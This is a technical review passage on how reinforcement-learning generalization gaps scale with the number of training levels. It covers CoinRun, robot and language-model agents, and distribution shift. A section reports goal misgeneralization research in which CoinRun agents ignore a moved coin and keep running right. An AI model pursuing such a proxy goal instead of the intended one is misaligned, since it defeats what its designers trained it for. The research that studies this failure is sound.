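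Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to drive between randomly placed cylinders, choosing among 50 versions of a simple steering rule. Each run scored 1 if the robot collided and 0 otherwise. The table compares a slightly tighter version of the bound, which holds with 99 percent probability, with the collision rate in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated collision rate |
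|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The extra environments cut the bound by almost half but hardly changed the collision rate, because 100 environments were already enough to find good rules among only 50 similar ones. The stronger guarantee is useful when safety matters, but someone who read the bound as a forecast would have expected the robot to improve much more.

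The bound of Bertran and colleagues is even less useful for predicting CoinRun scores. It depends on the mutual information between the training set and the trained network, which nobody knows in advance and which may change with $N$, the network and the length of training. The true gap can also shrink faster than the bound, and in CoinRun it eventually did.

### Testing for a power law

A power law has the form

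$$\text{gap} = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The square-root rule is the case $\alpha = 0.5$. The slope between two level counts is

$$\frac{\ln \text{gap}(N_2) - \ln \text{gap}(N_1)}{\ln N_2 - \ln N_1}$$

The slopes below are new calculations from the CoinRun scores of Cobbe and colleagues, not figures that they published.

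| Level counts | Nature-CNN | IMPALA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| 500 to 1,000 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | −0.44 | −0.90 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | −0.53 | −1.91 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | −1.27 | −1.12 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | −1.57 | −1.64 |

Neither network's gap follows a power law, which would give the same slope in every row. Nature-CNN's slope becomes 14 times as steep, and IMPALA-CNN's becomes more than five times as steep by 4,000 levels, after which its gap is too small to measure the slope reliably.

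The variation between the five runs is too small to explain these changes. For Nature-CNN, the slope is −0.11 between 100 and 500 levels and −1.27 between 4,000 and 8,000, with standard errors of about 0.01 and 0.2 calculated from that variation.

Comparing only the smallest and largest training sets would hide the bend in the curve. Nature-CNN's average log-log slope from 100 to 16,000 levels is −0.59, close to the square-root rule's −0.5. Applied to the gap at 100 levels, that rule predicts a gap of 5.2 points at 4,000 levels, but the measured gap was 11.8.

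The next table repeats the calculation for the five-layer network trained on up to 100,000 CoinRun levels and for RandomMazes.

| CoinRun levels | Five-layer network | RandomMazes levels | IMPALA-CNN with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | −0.12 | 1,000 to 2,000 | −0.30 |
| 300 to 1,000 | −0.20 | 2,000 to 4,000 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | −0.90 | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | −1.31 | 8,000 to 16,000 | −0.37 |
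| 10,000 to 30,000 | −0.87 | 16,000 to 32,000 | −1.08 |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | −1.23 | 32,000 to 64,000 | −2.58 |

In both games, the gap between training and test scores shrinks slowly when levels are added to a small training set and quickly when they are added to a large one. The shift from slow to quick comes at about 1,000 levels in one game and 16,000 in the other. The zero in RandomMazes is the step where training and test scores rose equally, so the gap stayed the same.

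The five-layer network gives the strongest evidence for a power law over part of the range. From 1,000 levels upwards, its slope varies around −1.1 without a clear trend, so a power law might hold once the training set is large enough. The gap would then shrink about twice as steeply as under the square-root rule. A researcher would still need to know where that part of the curve begins, and could not work this out from the smaller sets.

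### Exponential and S-shaped curves

Two other simple curves fit the measured gaps better. In an exponential curve, each additional level shrinks the gap by the same proportion:

$$\text{gap} = A\,e^{-N/\tau}$$

An S-shaped curve in $\log N$ starts nearly flat, drops and then levels off near zero:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{G}{1 + (N/h)^k}$$

$G$ is the gap on very small sets, $h$ is the number of levels that halves it, and $k$ controls how steeply it drops. The table shows each curve's typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, using the constants that best fit all the level counts. These fits are also new calculations.

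| Experiment | Power law | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Nature-CNN | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| CoinRun, five-layer network | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| RandomMazes | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The S-shaped curve has three adjustable constants and the others have two, so it should fit somewhat better even if it is no closer to the truth. The exponential still fits better in RandomMazes. Neither is clearly the right formula, and with only seven to nine points per experiment, many other curves would fit about as well.

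A harder test is to fit each curve to the gaps from small training sets and predict the gaps for larger ones. The next table shows the results of fitting the curves to only the CoinRun gaps at 100, 500 and 1,000 levels.

| Curve | Nature-CNN, 4,000 levels | Nature-CNN, 8,000 | IMPALA-CNN, 4,000 | IMPALA-CNN, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 19.6 | 17.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| S-shaped | 13.1 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
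| Exponential | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Measured | 11.8 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The power law greatly overestimates the remaining gap, and the exponential underestimates it. The S-shaped curve comes close for Nature-CNN at 4,000 levels, but its other predictions are 1.8 to 3.3 times too high. A researcher could not reliably use any of these curves to predict whether 4,000 levels would be enough.

### What distorts the curve

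A predictable curve is hard to establish partly because small gaps are hard to measure. IMPALA-CNN's gap at 16,000 levels was 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured value. Those possibilities are very far apart on a logarithmic scale. RandomMazes has slightly negative gaps from 128,000 levels upwards, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Dropping those points before fitting a line leaves only the results that happened to be positive.

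The gap must also flatten out on small training sets because scores are limited. It cannot exceed the training score minus the score an agent gets on new levels with hardly any useful training. CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels already solve about two-thirds of new ones, so their gap is at most about 33 percentage points.

Converting test scores to odds removes the upper limit, but the curve still bends. For the five-layer network, going from 100 to 1,000 training levels multiplied the odds of solving a new level by 1.7. The next tenfold increase multiplied them by 13, and the one after that by 3.7.

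Finally, Cobbe and colleagues kept total training time fixed, so agents with more levels practised each one less. A formula fitted to these results would apply at best to that training budget. In Keshari's Heist experiments, the gap widened in longer runs on the same 200 levels. A formula based on $N$ alone could not predict that change.

Performance does not necessarily follow a simple law as compute increases, either. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which varied compute rather than the number of levels, fitted laws that remained accurate on training runs with 10 to 100 times as much compute. But in Craftax, a generated survival game, the best achievable results did not follow a single straight line on logarithmic scales throughout training.

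### Power laws for robots

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports an approximate power law for real robot arms that learned by copying human demonstrations. One task was pouring from a bottle into a mug, and another was placing a computer mouse on a pad. The researchers trained on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and tested the robot on new ones. They fitted the law to the difference between the test score and a perfect score, not to the generalization gap.

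Adding new environments and objects helped much more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. With 32 pairs of environments and objects, the robots succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts in new environments. The researchers used the fitted law to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse-placing task would take 1,191 pairs. They did not test this prediction, which extrapolates far beyond the 32 pairs in the data.

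The evidence for the law is the strong correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities, but CoinRun shows that such a correlation can occur without a power law. Six of the CoinRun training sets, from 500 to 16,000 levels, also span a 32-fold range with a doubling at each step. The same calculation on their gaps gives correlations of −0.95 for Nature-CNN and −0.99 for IMPALA-CNN, although neither network's gap follows a power law. Six points that fall steadily will almost always lie fairly close to some straight line. The researchers also assumed the error would eventually reach zero, because they had too few points to estimate a floor.

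*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) varied the robot's body instead, using about 1,000 generated designs. Training on more bodies improved control of new ones, and the gains continued for longer with harder bodies. More data from the same bodies brought diminishing returns. The paper calls its evidence for a scaling law preliminary.

### Power laws for language-model agents

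The most detailed published laws come from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, who trained language models to use tools for mathematics, programming, web browsing and other tasks. They converted the success rate $p$ on held-out tasks into a loss, $L = -\ln p$, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the amount of one kind of data, $K$ is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much of that data the agent gets. They increased one kind of data at a time over a 32-fold range, usually with six points. The table gives the exponents for a model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and code.

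| What increased | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 |
| Tasks | 0.26 |
| Attempts at the same task in the same environment | 0.11 |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject. The environment exponent ranged from 0.35 to 0.46. As in CoinRun, the total amount of training stayed the same as environments were added. He and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so agents with more environments practised less in each.

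*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) uses "environment" only for a distinct set of rules, not for new goals or additional play under the same rules. By that definition, all the levels of a Procgen game belong to one environment.

He and colleagues separated several kinds of variation in their environments. Adding new worlds, such as a different app or collection of software, had an exponent of 0.44. The exponent was 0.28 for changing the tools and rules within a world and 0.07 for changing only the random seed. A new seed is the closest counterpart to a new Procgen level, but the 0.07 exponent does not apply to games, because these models had already learned a great deal from text and a new maze may be harder for an agent than a new seed was for them.

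Their formula does not turn the CoinRun curve into a straight line. With Nature-CNN's test scores converted to the same loss and $L_\infty$ set to zero, the slope steepens from −0.09 between 100 and 500 levels to −0.49 between 4,000 and 8,000. Any higher value of $L_\infty$ makes the later slope even steeper, so adding a floor cannot make the curve follow a power law.

He and colleagues used small training runs to work out how best to divide a larger budget between model size and the different kinds of data, and predicted a success rate of 51.7 percent. The measured rate was 51.3 percent. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, but it tests the combined formula at only one point, not the curve for environments. Their generator could produce only 384 distinct structures, so they reused some in other worlds to reach the planned 500 environments.

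Other studies of language models show improvement with more training environments but do not establish a formula for it. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. More environments consistently gave better results. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to almost 2,000 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and progress slowed after that. This resembles the S-shaped curve more than a constant rate of improvement, although the study did not fit a curve.

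### Predicting generalization from an agent's weights

Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict an agent's score on new levels from its network's weights instead of extrapolating from the number of training levels. They trained many small PPO agents, measured how each did on new levels, and then trained a second network to estimate that score. They built one version of this predictor that used the raw weights and another that used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and percentiles of the weights.

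| Game | Correlation using raw weights | Correlation using statistics |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

The predictions were accurate in MiniGrid, but in CoinRun even the better predictor explained only about a third of the variation between agents. Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to PPO's objective so that training would favour weights associated with good generalization. Averaged over 30 agents in each game, the modified version did better than ordinary PPO on new levels throughout training.

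Each MiniGrid agent trained on a single level, and each CoinRun agent trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 timesteps. The predictor therefore learned to distinguish agents trained on the same number of levels, and the experiment does not show whether it would work for agents trained on hundreds or thousands. It also predicts the test score, not the gap. After such short training, some agents had probably learned much more of the game than others, so the weights may partly reflect that progress rather than how well an agent's skills transfer.

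The method also requires training many agents on a game and testing them on new levels before it can predict anything about that game. For CoinRun, this meant training 3,000 agents and testing each on 500 new levels. A researcher who wants to know how PPO's gap changes with the number of levels could instead train a few agents on each of several larger sets of levels and measure the gap directly.

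## Test levels from a different distribution

For all the CoinRun and Procgen curves, the same generator built the training and test levels. A CoinRun agent trained on 16,000 levels may do as well on new levels as on familiar ones, but in Cobbe and colleagues' design every new level also has its coin at the far right. Equal performance on training and test levels is therefore no evidence of how the agent would do on levels that the generator would never make.

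Suppose the test levels come from some other distribution $q(c)$, and write $J_q(\pi)$ for the expected return on it. The drop from training levels to these test levels then has two parts:

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_q = (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}) + (J_{\text{test}} - J_q)$$

The difference $J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$ is the generalization gap, which shrinks as the number of training levels grows. The difference $J_{\text{test}} - J_q$ depends on how the two distributions differ and on what the agent learned. This second difference can stay large even with unlimited training levels.

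### Human-designed levels

Justesen and colleagues measured this drop in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They wrote a level generator for each of four games that came with five human-designed levels each. They used A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, to train agents on a new generated level in every episode. Some agents trained only at the highest difficulty, while for others the difficulty rose when they won and fell when they lost.

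The table compares scores on 30 new generated levels of the highest difficulty with scores on the five human-designed levels, using whichever kind of training did better on the generated levels. The percentages were calculated for this report, with random play as 0% and the maximum score as 100%.

| Game | Score, generated | Score, human-designed | Percentage, generated | Percentage, human-designed |
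|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 32.43 | 28.39 | 66 | 64 |
| Zelda | 4.51 | 2.41 | 65 | 28 |
| Boulderdash | 8.32 | 6.97 | 18 | 10 |
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 | 57 | 0 |

Almost all of the skill carried over in Solarfox, and none did in Frogs. The Solarfox result is the least certain because it comes from a single trained agent.

Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer depends heavily on the design of the generator. To compare the levels, they reduced 1,000 generated levels per game and the human-designed ones to points on a two-dimensional map. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space while the generated levels look more like caves. In Frogs, one human-designed level starts the player on a river, which never happens in the generated levels. But the other four lay near a group of generated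 levels, and the agents failed on those four too. In Zelda, the human-designed levels were not set apart from the generated ones, yet scores fell by almost half. Closeness on the map therefore predicts transfer poorly.

Because each game had only one generator, the effect of the generator can't be separated from the effect of the game. Two groups of Boulderdash agents provide better evidence, since they used the same generator at different settings. Agents that trained at the highest difficulty averaged 6.97 on the human-designed levels. Agents that trained with adaptive difficulty never got past easy levels and averaged 1.77, slightly below random play at 2.05.

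Training on a few levels of the same kind as the test level can also work better than training on an unlimited number of another kind. In Zelda, agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on a fifth. Agents trained for the same 60 million timesteps, but with a new generated level in every episode, scored 0.96 at best. On generated levels the ranking was reversed, with the agents trained on human-designed levels scoring 2.37 and those trained on generated levels scoring 4.28. The result on human-designed levels is suggestive at most, because it comes from a single test level.

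### New visual themes

A generator also limits what levels look like. CoinRun has 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents with PPO and an IMPALA-type network on 500 levels that used half of these themes, then tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. For example, the training levels had dirt, grass or planet surfaces, and the test levels had sand, snow or stone.

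Agents trained with Cutout solved 39.8 percent of the test levels. The IMPALA-CNN agents of Cobbe and colleagues, also trained on 500 levels, solved 80 percent of new levels with familiar themes, or 55 percent of those at the highest difficulty. The 55 percent figure is probably the fairer comparison, because Lee and colleagues used the released CoinRun code, which by default tests only at the highest difficulty. The new themes would then account for about 15 percentage points, but this is a rough estimate because training details differed between the two studies.

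A smaller experiment isolated the effect of appearance. Agents trained for 100 million timesteps on one level with one background, then played the same layout with 26 other backgrounds. Ordinary PPO agents solved the level every time with the familiar background and 34.6 percent of the time with the others. Dropout, batch normalization and L2 regularization did no better than ordinary PPO, although all three had helped CoinRun agents on new levels with familiar themes. Cutout raised the success rate only to 41.9 percent.

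Lee and colleagues' own method did much better, at 78.1 percent. It passes the image through a convolutional layer with random weights and redraws the weights at every training iteration, so colours and textures keep changing while the layout stays recognizable. An extra term in the objective trains the network to compute similar features with and without the random layer. In the 500-level experiment, this method solved 58.7 percent of the test levels.

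Real visual variety also helps. In a 3D maze game, ordinary PPO agents scored 55 on unfamiliar wall and floor styles after training with one combination of styles, and 218 after training with 16. Agents that used the random layer scored 358 after training with one combination. Adding maze layouts in the same style would not have exposed the agents to new wall or floor styles.

### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

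In ordinary CoinRun, an agent that always heads right will reach the coin even if it has learned nothing about coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained IMPALA-CNN agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 hard-mode levels, ten times as many levels as agents needed to close the generalization gap in any Procgen game. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable place.

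The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The average score alone can hide this and make it look like a moderate loss of skill, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with the same level count and training length. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that only moved and jumped to the right.

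Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value estimate, measured on 950 images from different stages of levels, was highest near the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 episodes in which the agent got there, it ran through the wall and kept going right. The agent had apparently learned two different substitutes for the coin: reaching the end wall in its value estimate, and moving right in its policy.

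The same team tested the published agent from the interpretability study. Its network had a feature that responded to coins, but the agent also ran past the moved coin. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will pursue.

### Why more levels could not have helped

Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the return for getting the coin and $R'(\pi, c)$ the return for reaching the right-hand end. On every level the generator can make, the two are equal, so for any set of training levels

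$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R'(\pi, c_i)$$

This holds whether training uses 100 levels, 100,000, or all four billion. PPO's training reward doesn't favor either goal at any of these sizes, so the network learns whichever goal is easier. Heading right is probably easier, since it requires recognizing almost nothing. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator cannot reveal the problem, because the equality holds there too.

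When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 percent of training levels, agents ran past it in testing about a third as often as when it was never moved. Moving it in more levels reduced this further. The added incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55 percent of the time, it loses 45 percent of the reward on 2 percent of levels, which is less than 1 percent of the total.

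Training levels don't have to include every object position that appears in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coin over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

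Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent learn from the test distribution without rewards. Their algorithm compared images from 50 levels with moved coins against the training images and proposed two goals. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 timesteps. The agent then got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. This is not a zero-shot result. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check it.

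### Language models on fixed puzzle layouts

Language-model agents bring knowledge from earlier training, which might change how many levels they need. In *Witness*, Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 puzzle games, each with at most ten fixed levels. In each game, the model draws a path across a grid and must discover the hidden rules that make a path valid.

Four of the games had an alternative set of levels with the same rules. The table shows the average number of levels completed, first on the training set and then on the alternative one. The bottom row is a new calculation.

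| Game | Before training | After 10 iterations | After 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ft10 | 1.19 / 0.75 | 6.44 / 5.94 | 3.75 / 5.00 |
| ft14 | 2.25 / 1.31 | 3.12 / 2.88 | 3.44 / 2.12 |
| ft15 | 2.81 / 2.12 | 2.50 / 2.62 | 1.88 / 2.31 |
| ft16 | 2.06 / 3.69 | 4.31 / 4.62 | 2.44 / 3.25 |
| Average | 2.08 / 1.97 | 4.09 / 4.02 | 2.88 / 3.17 |

After 10 iterations, the model had gained about two levels on both sets. Ning and colleagues conclude that varied levels are unnecessary and that they can concentrate on varied rules.

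The results are too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. Each average has a reported uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.8 levels, and almost two-thirds of the gain after 10 iterations comes from ft10. The model got worse on ft15's trained levels, and by 30 iterations it had lost more than half its average gain. According to the paper's labels, the two sets also differ at only two positions in ft10 and ft14, four in ft16 and six in ft15, so many of the "unseen" levels may be familiar.

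The experiment also did not vary the number of levels or rules, so it cannot show which matters more. The trained model improved from 67 to 122 solved levels out of 1,700 on 17 games with new rules, but nobody trained a comparison model on fewer games with more levels in each.

Pretraining probably explains part of the result. The model could complete some levels before any practice, and the same training did not improve a 9-billion-parameter model. Eight of the training games use rules from a published puzzle game, which the model may have read about. It also receives the board as text with a key to the symbols, so there are no backgrounds for it to overfit to. A Procgen agent, by contrast, starts from random weights and has to learn everything from images of its training levels.

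Another test suggests that training taught the model to carry out rules in general. On eight games outside the training set, where a score of about 100 matches human efficiency, telling the original model the rules raised its score only from 8.0 to 10.1. After 10 iterations of training, telling the model the rules raised its score from 15.9 to 47.7.

### More problems or more kinds of problem

*RLVE* provides better evidence that variety of rules matters. Each of Zeng and colleagues' environments can generate unlimited problems for a task such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. A model trained on one environment therefore already had unlimited levels, yet models trained on more environments still did better on unfamiliar environments. Each larger collection of environments contained the smaller ones, so the result could partly depend on which environment they started with.

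*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly compares a model trained on 20,000 problems of one type with a model trained on 20,000 problems spread over four types. The second model did better on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) also fixes the total, at 7,680 training samples, and scores models separately on new problems from their training environments and on 30 held-out environments. Separate scores would show whether a model had failed to learn its training environments or had learned them but failed to transfer beyond them.

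More training problems may still help. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) found that performance rose with both the number of generated tools and the number of training tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments and reports steady gains with diminishing returns. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so one would expect a smaller gain anyway.

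Transfer between environments is often weak. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models on one environment at a time, from a set of five that included a shopping site and a simulated household. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. Scores in the other four environments rose by only about 3 points for both models. Training the larger model on a grid world called BabyAI lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment was much stronger. After training on easy shopping tasks only, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

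Similarity between environments does not reliably predict transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, transferred well to SciWorld, a much more realistic domain. The study suggests that training on environments with detailed observations and long chains of reasoning best preserves skills in other environments, but it covers few domains and its evidence is only indicative.
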